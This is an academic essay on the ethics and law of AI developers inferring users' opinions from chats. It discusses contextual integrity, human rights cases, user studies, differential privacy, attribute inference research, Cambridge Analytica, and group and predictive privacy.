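Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, bases her theory of privacy on the norms that govern how information moves in a particular setting. For example, a doctor whose patient reports a lump may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. As Rumbold and Wilson summarise the theory, these norms depend on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which it is shared. Nissenbaum calls respect for these norms contextual integrity, and holds that they apply in public places as well as private ones.

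A user might describe her father's last weeks to a chatbot to get help with a eulogy. If the developer infers and records a moral conviction from her account, then uses it to make policy, both the type of information and its purpose have changed. Under this argument, the inference breaches the norms under which she wrote, even though no outsider receives anything.

This explains why the same guess might be harmless from a friend and objectionable from a company. But chatbots are new and their norms are unsettled. If companies infer opinions for long enough, users may come to expect it, and a theory based only on existing norms would then give no grounds for objecting. Nissenbaum addresses this by judging a new practice by whether it serves the values and purposes of the setting. For an assistant, those presumably include letting people ask a difficult question without declaring a position.

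### The secret ballot and freedom of thought

The political arguments begin with the secret ballot, which Britain introduced in 1872, largely to stop landlords and employers from bribing or threatening voters. John Stuart Mill had opposed it because he thought a vote affects other people and voters should answer for it in public. Secrecy is now compulsory in most elections, so that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. Defenders of a right against inference argue that a state that goes to this trouble to hide people's political choices should not let companies reconstruct them.

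The comparison with the secret ballot supports part of the case against inferring people's opinions. A prediction of how someone voted would not help a vote buyer, because it would be the same whether or not the voter kept the bargain. It could help a landlord who wants to evict likely opponents, and a tenant could not escape by voting as instructed. But the secret ballot protects voters from what others might do with the information, so the comparison gives a reason to restrict predictions that powerful people could use, and much less reason to think that a prediction nobody uses has wronged anyone.

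Human rights law protects a broader freedom to keep one's convictions to oneself. In *Alexandridis v. Greece* (2008), a lawyer had to take an oath before he could practise. Under the procedure, he was presumed to be an Orthodox Christian, so he had to reveal that he was not one to make a solemn declaration instead. The European Court of Human Rights found that this violated his freedom of religion. It held that states may not oblige people to disclose their religious beliefs, or to act in a way that lets others conclude whether they hold any.

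*Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010) concerned a man from the Alevi religious community whose identity card gave his religion as Islam. During the dispute, Turkey changed its law to let people leave the entry blank. The court found this insufficient because a blank would itself set the holder apart, and it objected to having a religion box at all. But in *Wasmuth v. Germany* (2011), it accepted a tax card showing that the holder owed no church tax, partly because the entry revealed so little about his beliefs.

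The first two judgments are relevant to inference because they recognise that people can give away a belief without stating it, but they do not settle the case of a private developer. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, although it sometimes requires them to protect people from one another. More importantly, the Greek lawyer and the Turkish cardholder had no real choice, whereas the woman chose to write to a chatbot and did not have to reveal anything. The analogy would be closer if her employer or a benefits office made her use the chatbot.

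Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, came closer to the problem in a 2021 report to the General Assembly on freedom of thought. He proposed that the freedom includes not having to disclose one's thoughts, not being punished for them, not having them impermissibly altered, and living in conditions that allow free thought. The report discusses new technologies as well as older threats such as torture. It does not bind states or companies, but its reasoning extends to inference more easily than the court's, because the freedom not to disclose a thought protects people less when software can infer it.

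International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, so no public benefit can justify interfering with it. This creates a problem for extending the right to cover inferences about beliefs. If every such inference interfered with the right, a canvasser who guessed a household's politics from its garden would be violating human rights. Lawyers would need to explain which inferences are serious enough to count as interference.

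### What users mind

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States about inferences from their own chats. They built a tool that read each person's exported history and listed conclusions the person had never stated. Participants picked one inference from each of six categories, such as relationships and goals. The tool added the one it scored as most sensitive among those they had not picked. This produced 215 ratings.

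Average comfort was 3.97 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for 12 that they found intrusive but unsurprising. Discomfort therefore depended on whether people had expected the system to be able to make the inference, as well as on what it inferred.

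Participants' comfort also varied with who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers did, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Several people objected when the system treated something they had typed for a task as a fact about themselves. Both patterns fit contextual integrity better than the view that inference is wrong whoever does it.

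The study is limited as evidence about political opinions. It had no separate category for them, its participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and people who hate the idea of such a tool were unlikely to volunteer. Monteiro and colleagues also did not ask about using inferences to decide how an assistant should treat everyone. The woman in the example never learns of the prediction, so if making it was wrong, her feelings about it cannot be the reason.

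Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested whether people can tell what a language model could infer from a text. They showed each of 240 US adults four short synthetic comments, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or place of birth. For each comment, participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. On average they identified the right attribute 48 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent expected from guessing. Eight per cent of participants got all four right, and 14 per cent got none.

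The participants then tried to rewrite each comment to stop a model from making the inference. They succeeded 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for ChatGPT. One person hid a business degree by changing "MBA" to "my degree". Another left "MBA" in and deleted the word "career-wise", which did not prevent the inference.

These results weaken Mainz's suggestion that people who share information online can be taken to have accepted the inferences. People may know that companies draw conclusions about them but have little idea which conclusions a particular sentence allows. However, Wang and colleagues did not include political views among the attributes, and the comments were not the participants' own. Once participants knew what a model could infer, 44 per cent were at least slightly concerned about all four comments, while 28 per cent were not concerned about any.

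### Self-censorship

If any remark might expose a conviction, people may stop asking questions or trying out ideas. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell suddenly after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. In *Under Surveillance*, an experiment published the same year, Elizabeth Stoycheff found that reminding people of government monitoring made some of them less willing to voice an unpopular opinion on Facebook.

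Both studies concern governments that watch what people read and write, and people may not fear a company that averages opinions the way they fear the police. The Wikipedia study also cannot show why each reader stayed away. Monteiro and colleagues measured people's reactions but not their later behaviour, so it is still unknown whether seeing such inferences makes people write less to a chatbot.

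The self-censorship argument also has a limit that better data would not remove. People can censor themselves in response to a company inferring their opinions only if they know or suspect it does so. The argument therefore counts against a general practice that people know about, but does not show that a secret, isolated inference wrongs anyone. People who want to hide a view are also poor at telling which words reveal it, so they may have to avoid whole subjects.

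### The objection from everyday guessing

People guess each other's politics constantly, from accents, newspapers and cars, and few think this violates anyone's rights. Mainz generalizes this, arguing that someone who obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one example, Jones often tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of that truck usually vote Republican, and concludes that Jones probably does too. Jones would rather Tim didn't know. But Jones told him about the truck, and the data were public, so it is hard to say at which step Tim did anything wrong.

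Mainz also thinks that the opposing view is too demanding. If Tim knows the correlation and knows that he cannot help drawing the conclusion, he would have to look away when Jones drives home or cover his ears when Jones starts talking. This objection draws on Thomson's claim that nobody violates a right to privacy simply by knowing something. On this view, rights can forbid certain ways of finding things out but not thoughts themselves.

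A developer cannot use the second part of this defence, because predicting the views of a million people takes deliberate effort. The developer has to gather survey answers, train a model and run it, and it can choose not to without having to shut out information it would otherwise come across. Running a model is also an action, so a rule against it would not police anyone's thoughts.

Mainz anticipates this and replies that Tim's computer also does the inferring in the example, and that Tim still does nothing wrong. The reply depends on the principle that harmless steps cannot add up to a violation. Rumbold and Wilson cast doubt on that principle by describing a program called Creepy, which collected the locations recorded in a person's posted photos and tweets and mapped them to show where the person lived and worked. Each item was public, yet most people would object to a stranger making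 the map. Mainz could say that the real problem is what the stranger plans to do, but many people would also object to a stranger who was only curious.

Even if Mainz's principle is correct, it covers only inferences from information the developer obtained legitimately. Mainz allows in a footnote that asking someone for facts may amount to obtaining them by deception if the asker knows the person does not realise what those facts reveal. A company that encouraged people to confide in an assistant while planning to infer their moral views would come close to that, unless it clearly asked permission first. Mainz and his opponents may therefore disagree less about chat data than their examples suggest.

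Defenders of a right against inference often add that companies infer on a vast scale. Mainz replies that scale makes no difference in principle. The reply is sound as far as it goes, since harmless guesses do not become wrongs because there are many of them. Scale does, however, leave people with less control. Jones can avoid one nosy neighbour or tell him he is mistaken, but he can do little about a system that reads everything he types.

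The permanence of stored predictions is a weaker argument that the inference itself wrongs the person. A stored prediction can outlast the opinion it describes, which is a good reason to delete it. But if making the inference wrongs the person, it does so even when the prediction is deleted a second later.

Machine processing may even count against the claim that the inference itself wrongs the person. Some philosophers hold that people lose privacy only when somebody learns a fact about them. If no employee ever sees the woman's score, nobody learns anything new about her. The title of Munch's essay *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* suggests a reply, that the agency might have violated people's right to privacy without diminishing their privacy. Munch's dissertation explains how this could happen, arguing that an attempt to obtain information can be wrong because of what it might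 have uncovered. If the software deletes its prediction at once, the complaint would then be that the developer took a risk with the woman's secret. The seriousness of that risk depends on the safeguards, so this complaint is weaker than the claim that every inference violates her right to privacy.

### Wrong guesses

Suppose the model wrongly infers that the woman supports assisted dying. The inference exposes no secret, and on the view that privacy is lost only through knowledge, she has lost no privacy. Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief could violate someone's right to privacy. Basu and Schroeder's example suggests that a false belief can still wrong someone, since the man has a complaint precisely because he had not been drinking.

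Users seem to mind inaccurate inferences more than accurate ones. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, people were uncomfortable with 15 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate, or 9 per cent. They were uncomfortable with 22 of those they rated inaccurate, which is roughly two-thirds of the total of about 34 implied by the published percentages. Some of the mistakes were simple confusions, as when the system mistook details in a pasted job description for facts about the user.

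People seem to have different complaints depending on whether the guess is correct. A correct guess takes away the woman's choice about whether to reveal her view, while a wrong one attributes to her a view she rejects. If the developer counts that wrong guess, it helps to produce a rule she opposes. To correct the mistake, she would have to tell the developer what she really thinks, which she wanted to keep private.

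## The case that learning from statistics is not a privacy violation

To guess the woman's view on assisted dying, the developer needed both her chats and a pattern learned from other people's answers. Researchers who think that learning such a pattern violates nobody's privacy would ask only whether anyone's own data leaked. They would direct any complaint about the guess at whoever uses it to do harm.

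### Smoking and cancer

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork (2011) gives the standard example in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker who took part. Her premiums would have risen just as much if she had not taken part. The study may also help her by giving her a reason to join a stop-smoking programme. Dwork attributes the harm to the finding rather than to Mary's participation.

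If a study violated people's privacy whenever someone learned anything new about them from it, every useful study of smokers would violate the privacy of every smoker. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which concerns the 2020 US census, makes this objection to an older method that compares what an observer believes about someone before and after a data release.

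Dwork also argues that privacy in statistics cannot work like secrecy in cryptography. A good cipher lets the recipient read a message but keeps an eavesdropper from learning anything. A published statistic doesn't allow this separation, because the analyst who learns from it may also want to misuse it. Any measure that kept an adversary from learning that smokers get cancer would also keep doctors from learning it.

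The smoking example came up in a public dispute in 2021. The US Census Bureau planned to protect its 2020 figures with differential privacy, a technique that limits what anyone can learn from a single person's record. Kenny and colleagues tested the plan by predicting the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. They found that the predictions were as accurate with the newly protected data as with the 2010 census data, and took this as a sign that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

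In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021), ten specialists, including Bun and Desfontaines, replied that a good system should produce exactly this result. They argued that the predictor had learned how names and places go with ethnicity across the population, but had not learned anyone's census answers. If a voter moved across the country, her predicted ethnicity could change even though her actual ethnicity had not. They wrote that calling such a prediction a privacy violation would "define science to be a privacy attack".

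This seems to me a sound defence of the census. The Bureau owed its respondents confidentiality for their answers, and the experiment did not show that it had exposed any. The argument is less persuasive for applying a pattern to a named person than for learning the pattern. Bun and colleagues say that the prediction is not about the individual, partly because it does not follow her when she moves house, but a prediction based on two years of her chats does follow her. In the smoking example, the observer has also already been told that the man smokes. The developer gets the equivalent fact by analysing private conversations, and the example does not address whether it may do that.

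### The definition of differential privacy

Before differential privacy, organisations often tried to protect people's privacy by removing names from data sets. Dwork lists cases where this failed, including those of a governor of Massachusetts, whose medical records were identified, and Thelma Arnold, whom reporters identified from search logs that the internet company AOL had released as anonymous. Removing names did not protect people from outsiders who already had information from other sources.

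Differential privacy is a property of the analysis. Let *M* be an analysis with some randomness in it, usually noise added to the totals. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for all data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for every set *S* of possible results,

$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. The inequality must hold in both directions because either data set can be *D*. The inequality also rules out publishing raw records, because a result that is impossible without somebody's record must also be impossible with it.

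The guarantee holds whatever else an observer knows. If an insurer consults a protected database before deciding whether to cover someone, her presence in the database can hardly change the decision. NIST, the US standards agency, explains the idea in its training slides by comparing the real world with one where you live in a cabin off the grid. Analysts reach almost the same results in both, so any harm from the analysis would also have come to you in the cabin.

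### What Ana's own answer adds

Suppose a developer surveys some of its users about whether the assistant should explain the legal options for assisted dying to anyone who raises the subject, and publishes the results with ε set at 0.1. An observer who knows nothing of Ana's opinion puts the chance that she favours the idea at 50 per cent. The survey shows that 80 per cent of people like Ana favour it. The observer raises the estimate to 80 per cent, and would do so whether or not Ana had taken part.

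To see how much her own answer can add, imagine the most dangerous kind of observer, one who already knows every other respondent's answer. From those answers the observer puts the chance for Ana at 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. When the developer publishes its result, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \dfrac{\Pr[\text{result} \mid \text{Ana said yes}]}{\Pr[\text{result} \mid \text{Ana said no}]}$

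The two cases in the fraction differ only in Ana's record, so the fraction cannot exceed 1.105. The odds can rise to at most 4.42 to 1, a probability of about 81.6 per cent. If the result lowers the odds instead, the probability cannot fall below about 78.4 per cent.

This calculation treats replacing one record as a single difference. In Dwork's version, a single difference is adding or removing a record, so changing Ana's yes to a no takes two steps. The limit on the fraction is then $e^{0.2}$, or 1.22, and the ceiling is about 83 per cent. Anyone comparing two systems advertised with an ε of 0.1 needs to know which version each one uses.

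Differential privacy therefore limits the last couple of points but not the move from 50 to 80. If 99 per cent of people like Ana favoured the idea, the observer could become 99 per cent sure of her view, and a smaller ε would not help her unless it added so much noise that the survey was useless. Differential privacy may permit most of what strangers can work out about a view that someone wants to keep secret.

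The limit also loosens quickly as ε grows. If we start again from 80 per cent and count a replaced record as one difference, the ceiling is 91.6 per cent when ε is 1 and 99.8 per cent when ε is 5. Privacy losses add up across analyses, so ten surveys with an ε of 0.1 each can reveal as much about Ana as one survey with an ε of 1. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, in part because people appear in many databases over a lifetime.

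All of this protects Ana as a survey respondent. Suppose the developer trains its model on the survey under differential privacy and then runs the model on somebody's chats. Those chats were never in the training data, so the guarantee does not restrict what the developer concludes from them. The million users in the assisted-dying example are in this position. If the developer truthfully announced that it had trained its model with differential privacy, they still would not know whether it had guessed their views.

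### Imputation and leakage

An attacker who uses a model to guess people's secrets might have made the same guesses without it, so correct guesses alone do not show that the model leaked anything. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* gives a simple example, in which someone predicts that every person in a census block belongs to the block's largest racial group. The guess is often correct, but the Census Bureau intends readers to know which group is largest, and the paper calls this a "simple inference non-attack". Francis and Wagner (2024) examined prominent papers on attacks against strong anonymisation and found that several overstated the risk, in some cases because they had no correct baseline for what an attacker could guess without a leak.

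Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, built such a baseline for machine-learning models. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows most of a person's record and uses a model to work out the missing sensitive part. Jayaraman and Evans compared this with ordinary imputation from a separate sample of people, without the model. Only the extra success from having the model counts as leakage.

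The experiments used 925,128 records of Texas hospital patients and 1,676,013 records from US census data. They trained one small neural network on 50,000 of the hospital patients to predict which operation a patient had, and another on 50,000 people from the census data to predict whether someone earned more than $90,000 a year. The attacker then tried to pick out Hispanic patients in the hospital data and Asian people in the census data, which neither network was trained to do.

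In three of four tests, three of the attacks from earlier research did no better than always guessing the most common answer, and the best attack was about as accurate as imputation. Averages can hide a danger to a few people, so Jayaraman and Evans also counted how many of the attacker's 100 most confident guesses were right. They varied the number of other records the attacker could learn from. Picking 100 hospital patients at random would give about 28 correct answers.

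| Records the attacker has | Correct without the model | Correct when querying the model | Correct when inspecting its inner workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

When an attacker had 5,000 records, access to the model added almost nothing to imputation. With 50 records, imputation did slightly worse than chance, while an attacker who could look inside the network was right half the time. That attacker inferred Hispanic ethnicity from the ten internal units whose activity best tracked it, although nobody had trained the network to predict ethnicity. The gap was wider in the census data, where imputation with 500 records found 25 Asian people in its top 100 guesses and the internal units alone found 82.

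In an average run, Jayaraman and Evans's attack confidently and correctly identified about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic, though it was wrong about nearly as many others. When they deleted those 39 patients from the training data and retrained the network, the attack still exposed about 23 of them. Training with differential privacy at an ε of 1 did not help either, and it cut the hospital network's accuracy on new patients from 46 to 30 per cent. The attack also worked about equally well on people who had never been in the training data, because the network had learned a pattern in the population that withholding one record did not remove.

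Dwork's definition predicts this, since it allows analysts to learn patterns. But Jayaraman and Evans argue that a leaked pattern can still be harmful. Everyone knows that smoking causes cancer, so an insurer learns nothing new from a model that reveals it. But a company that holds both people's chats and their survey answers may be the only one that knows how the way people write to a chatbot relates to what they think about assisted dying. If that company publishes its model, outsiders with a handful of examples might be able to make guesses they could not have made before. Jayaraman and Evans point out that a person harmed by such a guess will not care whether it came from the training records or the pattern behind them.

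The experiments used small networks and tables of demographic facts, so they don't show how much a large language model would reveal about people's opinions. They do show that a developer that wants to release a model trained on its users' views should compare what attackers can infer with and without the model, and should include attackers who start out knowing little. This comparison matters less for the developer's own guesses, because the developer already has the data.

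### Rules on use

If learning patterns is harmless but some uses of them are not, lawmakers might do best to regulate the uses. A legislature could forbid insurers to charge smokers more without restricting research on smoking and cancer. Similarly, it could let a developer average its users' predicted views on assisted dying but forbid it to sell a list of opponents or give those users worse answers.

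Solove (2024) reaches a similar position in *Data Is What Data Does* by examining problems in privacy law. Many statutes give extra protection to data about politics, religion and health, and some extend it to data from which others can infer such things. Because machine learning can infer something sensitive from almost any personal data, the extra protection could end up covering nearly all of it and put most organisations in breach. Solove would instead base protection on the harm and risk involved.

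Mainz draws a more permissive conclusion from the argument about Tim and the pickup truck: lawmakers who want the law to follow morality should probably not extend privacy rules to inferences from legitimately obtained information. Mainz accepts that Facebook may wrong people when it infers their politics, but suggests that the wrong lies in how the inferences are used, for example to manipulate voters with tailored advertisements or to steer false stories towards people likely to believe them.

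The two proposals give different results when a company has built a file of predicted opinions and done nothing with it. Mainz would see no violation of privacy if the inputs were legitimate. Solove counts the risks of collecting and transferring data as well as using it, so a law based on Solove's proposal could restrict the file before anyone misused it.

Governments could misuse predictions too. Mainz mentions that authorities deciding on parole already forecast which prisoners will reoffend. Those forecasts concern conduct, but an agency could use much the same methods to screen visa applicants or civil servants for their politics. Even fairly inaccurate scores could do damage, because people the software wrongly marked as disloyal might never learn why they had been refused.

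### What Cambridge Analytica did

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy and the main brand of the British company SCL Elections, is the best-known case of a company that inferred people's politics in order to influence them. Much of what people believe about it comes from its own sales pitch and its critics. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO (2020), wrote a final letter to Parliament setting out what its investigators could establish.

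The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University whose Facebook app included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app. It also collected data on their Facebook friends, unless those friends had restricted this in their settings, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people. Kogan modelled their personalities from the pages they had liked. In June 2014, his company agreed to sell data to SCL.

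SCL matched data on about 30 million American voters with its existing files by name, date of birth and location. The resulting profiles included scores for how often each person voted and whether they were likely a Republican or a Democrat. Software then produced further scores for partisanship and for interest in subjects such as gay rights, the Bible and the National Rifle Association. SCL used the scores to find groups of similar people whom a campaign might target.

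The investigators showed that the company had attached predicted political views to millions of named people. The ICO concluded that the purpose was probably targeted advertising, and it suspected that campaigns had used some of the data, including in the 2016 presidential election. But it could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of a campaign had used Kogan's data, or which of his data it had used.

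The evidence also suggests that the company oversold itself. It advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. Its methods came mostly from free, widely available software. The models had some success with people whose data had trained them, but the ICO thought they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff also had doubts.

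The investigators traced how data moved between companies, and the letter does not estimate whether advertisements changed anyone's vote. The claim that Cambridge Analytica's profiles decided the 2016 election is therefore unproven. The weakness of the models makes it less plausible, though a campaign that sends enough advertisements can gain something from a crude score.

The ICO found that the company had no involvement in the British referendum on leaving the EU beyond early enquiries about UK Independence Party data. Kogan's data could not have played a part, because the data SCL received was about American voters. Some newspapers and campaigners treated this as a general acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that the ICO's letter only answered a parliamentary committee's questions and was limited in scope, and that well-informed critics had never made the allegation it supposedly dismissed.

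The case is awkward for both sides. People who think inference itself is wrong cannot rely on it much, because the data was suspect before the company inferred anything from it. Most of the friends whose data Kogan took had never used the app, so even Mainz's defence of inference may not cover them. People who would regulate harmful uses have to say what the harmful use was. Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty, and SCL was convicted and fined £18,000 for not complying with an enforcement notice, but nobody had to prove that a prediction had influenced a voter.

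### Whether rules on use come too late

A law against misusing predictions does little for people once a stored file has leaked or passed to a court or a new owner.

Some of this happened to Kogan's data, which began with a personality quiz and ended up in a political database. The ICO found data in several people's private Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that Kogan's company had shared some of it with two universities and another firm. In April 2017 SCL's director, Alexander Nix, certified to Facebook that SCL had permanently deleted everything it had received. The investigators later found that employees were confused about how well the deletion had worked. Some of SCL's other files looked like American voter data exposed in earlier security breaches.

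Rules on use are also hard to enforce. The ICO opened its investigation in 2017 and spent three years examining 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, but still could not determine which of Kogan's data a given campaign had used. A regulator that has to prove a harmful use will often face the same difficulty. It could more easily check whether a company holds a list of people's names and their predicted opinions.

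Defenders of statistical learning can reply that stated opinions carry the same risk. A thief can steal a party's membership list or a pollster's files, and few people would ban either. The usual remedy is good security and a short time limit on keeping the data. This reasonably answers the danger of theft, although party members and survey respondents, unlike the subjects of a prediction, chose to put their views on record. Defenders who accept this remedy for predictions also concede that the law may regulate more than use, because a duty to delete predictions, or never to write them down, applies before anyone has misused them. Solove's approach allows such a duty, and Mainz could support it as a precaution without calling the prediction a violation.

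If the developer deletes a million predicted views on assisted dying but keeps the model and the chats, it can produce the list again whenever a court or a new owner asks for it. To prevent this, it would have to destroy the model or unlink the chats from the accounts. Even a complete ban on predicting opinions would leave the chats, and someone else could still use a model to infer opinions from them. But a ban would prevent the developer from creating a list that a thief could use without the chats or a model.

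## The case that the harm falls on groups and on people outside the data

Some theorists think that much of the harm is hidden when the analysis starts from one person, as it does when a philosopher asks whether someone with a secret view has a complaint, or a computer scientist asks whether a survey leaked someone's answer. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), who edited the essay collection *Group Privacy*, point out that analysts of very large data sets are seldom interested in anyone in particular. The analysts look for types of people and then act on everyone who fits the type. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, looks for harm to each of them and gives each of them rights over their own data, an approach the editors consider too narrow.

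Suppose the developer finds that users who write about parish life mostly oppose assisted dying, and has the assistant say less about the legal options to anyone who writes about parish life. The finding then affects people who joined after the data was collected and supplied none of it.

### Groups that know themselves and groups that software creates

Members of a parish, trade union or patients' association know they are a group, recognise one another, and usually have someone who can speak for them. A model can also sort people into groups that nobody has heard of, such as users who write after midnight about a sick parent and also ask for help with church documents. These people have never met, do not know they have anything in common, and may stop being a group when the developer next retrains the model.

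Taylor and colleagues argue that every group starts with somebody's choice of a property, so the midnight writers can have group privacy as well as the parish. Someone looking for children who need an adult with them will divide a busload of passengers differently from someone looking for pensioners entitled to a discount. Software that picks people out by religion may therefore infringe the group's privacy at the moment it creates the group, and the editors hold that the group has a right to its privacy even if its members never find out. The essays differ on whether this privacy belongs to the members, as a set of blue things is blue because each of them is, or to the group itself, as a pile of light objects can be heavy.

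The phrase "group privacy" also has two quite different meanings. One is the secrecy of what members tell one another. A prayer group whose members have confessed to each other their doubts about Church teaching has this kind of privacy as long as the bishop doesn't find out. It is more than the sum of each member's own privacy, because each has already told the others her secret. The other meaning is protection from what outsiders can infer about people who share some feature, which the philosophers Loi and Christen call inferential privacy.

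The prayer group can plausibly hold a right to its shared secrets, because it can decide together to waive the right and can complain if someone violates it. Users who merely write alike can do neither as a group, so any right against inference would seem to belong to each of them separately.

### Data from a willing minority

*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) focuses more on where predictions come from than on what a group is. Even if only a small percentage of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples to learn from. A model trained on those examples can estimate the orientation of everyone else, including people who deliberately left the box empty, so what the company can predict about them depends on what other users chose to share.

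In the assisted-dying example, 2,000 users volunteered their answers and 1,000,000 did not. Suppose 100 of the volunteers often write about parish life, and 70 of those 100 oppose having the assistant explain the legal options to anyone who raises the subject. If the same share of the other users write about parish life, the model will assign each of those 50,000 people a 70 per cent chance of being opposed.

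Even if all 2,000 volunteers read a clear notice and gladly agreed to it, the 50,000 people who did not answer the survey have no say over that agreement, and staying out of the survey does not prevent predictions about them. If one of the 100 volunteers withdraws, the share of opponents stays within a percentage point of 70 per cent. Even if half of them withdrew at random, the developer would still have about 35 opponents among 50 people, and would make much the same predictions with a wider margin of error. Removing the volunteers' names would not change the predictions either, because the model relies only on the link between how people write and what they think. Mühlhoff concludes that anyone who consents to such a use of their data is deciding for many other people.

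This is right about training the model, but a user could still refuse consent when the developer runs it, because the developer needs her chats to make a prediction about her. Mühlhoff expects few people to refuse, because data of this kind seem harmless to them. Evidence that people are poor at judging what a text reveals supports this. Someone who has never used the assistant has even less control, because anyone with a copy of her parish newsletter could give the model enough to make a guess about her.

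Mühlhoff offers two definitions of predictive privacy. Under the narrower one, a company violates it by predicting personal information about people without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The broader one is a protection that a whole community should have against the predictive power of large data holders, whether or not they have used it yet. Neither definition depends on whether the prediction is correct. Going from "seven in ten people like her are opponents" to "she is an opponent" means betting on a single case, which Mühlhoff calls crossing the prediction gap, and a wrong bet can harm her as much as a right one. Mühlhoff criticizes Loi and Christen's concept of inferential privacy for leaving out such bets, because it covers only logically valid inferences.

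In Dwork's example, a study's general finding about smoking affects Mary, a smoker, only when her insurer uses it to raise her premium. Mühlhoff argues that the law should intervene earlier, when a company builds its model, because running the finished model on another million people costs almost nothing.

### Data as a relation between people

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from an imagined case. Adam used to belong to a gang and regrets it. He posts photos of his tattoos on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels them as gang tattoos, hoping this will help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains a recognition tool on the photos, and the police use the tool to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

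Nobody coerced or deceived Adam, and he approves of the result, so a lawyer who examines only his dealings with the company, which Viljoen calls a vertical relation, will find nothing to object to. The problem is in the horizontal relation between Adam and Ben, who may never have dealt with the company. Stronger rights for Adam would not help Ben, because Adam would use them to share his photos. Paying Adam would not help Ben either. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* points out that a woman might let Google collect her data for a wage, and the company would still use it to profile other people who share her classifications.

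The 2,000 volunteers are in Adam's position and the 50,000 parish writers are in Ben's. Economists might call the effect on the 50,000 an externality, like smoke from a factory, but Viljoen thinks this misdescribes it. A factory owner doesn't want the smoke, whereas a company collects Adam's data largely to learn about people like Ben. The developer also recruited its volunteers to draw conclusions about everyone else.

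Much of the social value of data comes from relating people to one another, so Viljoen does not conclude that companies should stop using data this way. In Viljoen's view, data collection is wrong when it creates or deepens unjust relations, for instance by helping some people dominate others. Whether the developer's prediction is wrong by this standard depends on what the parish writers gain or lose by it.

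### What a group stands to lose

Members of a group may be harmed when an AI treats them according to the group's average opinion. Suppose 50,000 people write to an assistant about parish life, and it tells all of them less about the legal options because of what 35,000 of them think. The other 15,000 or so get less information than they wanted.

Dissenters can also go uncounted. If the developer labels each of the 50,000 people with their more likely view, it records 50,000 opponents and no supporters. Adding up the probabilities instead gives 15,000 supporters, which is about right, but doesn't identify them. Outsiders could not tell from the finished rule which method the developer had used.

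A correct figure can do harm too. Suppose the developer publishes an estimate that 95 per cent of the members of a small church oppose assisted dying. A neighbour who knows that someone belongs to the church can now be almost certain of her view, and people who object to that view can choose the church as a place to protest. No record has leaked, and the estimate could have been published under differential privacy. *A Theory of Group Privacy* describes more generally how other people can weaken someone's autonomy and control over her social identity through the groups she belongs to, even while she remains anonymous.

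If the developer also announces that it wrote the rule to respect what Catholics want, Catholics who disagree will have to dispute a claim about their own convictions that no Catholic has made.

### How language models portray groups

Researchers have tested whether dissenters disappear when language models answer surveys as particular kinds of people. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two surveys, one with 10 questions on social attitudes in the United States and one with 16 questions on values in 63 countries. They measured how much of the variation in answers came from the group a person belonged to. The measure is 0 if group membership gives no clue to the answer and 1 if it settles the answer.

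Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 per cent among those simulated by the models. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5 per cent among real Americans and up to about 67 per cent among simulated ones. The models exaggerated differences between groups by a factor of two to four, and a team using them to find the group most attached to a view would have picked the wrong group at least half the time. But when Chen and colleagues asked for percentages instead of single answers, most of the models reproduced the overall spread of opinion fairly well, so a developer that checked only the totals would have missed these errors.

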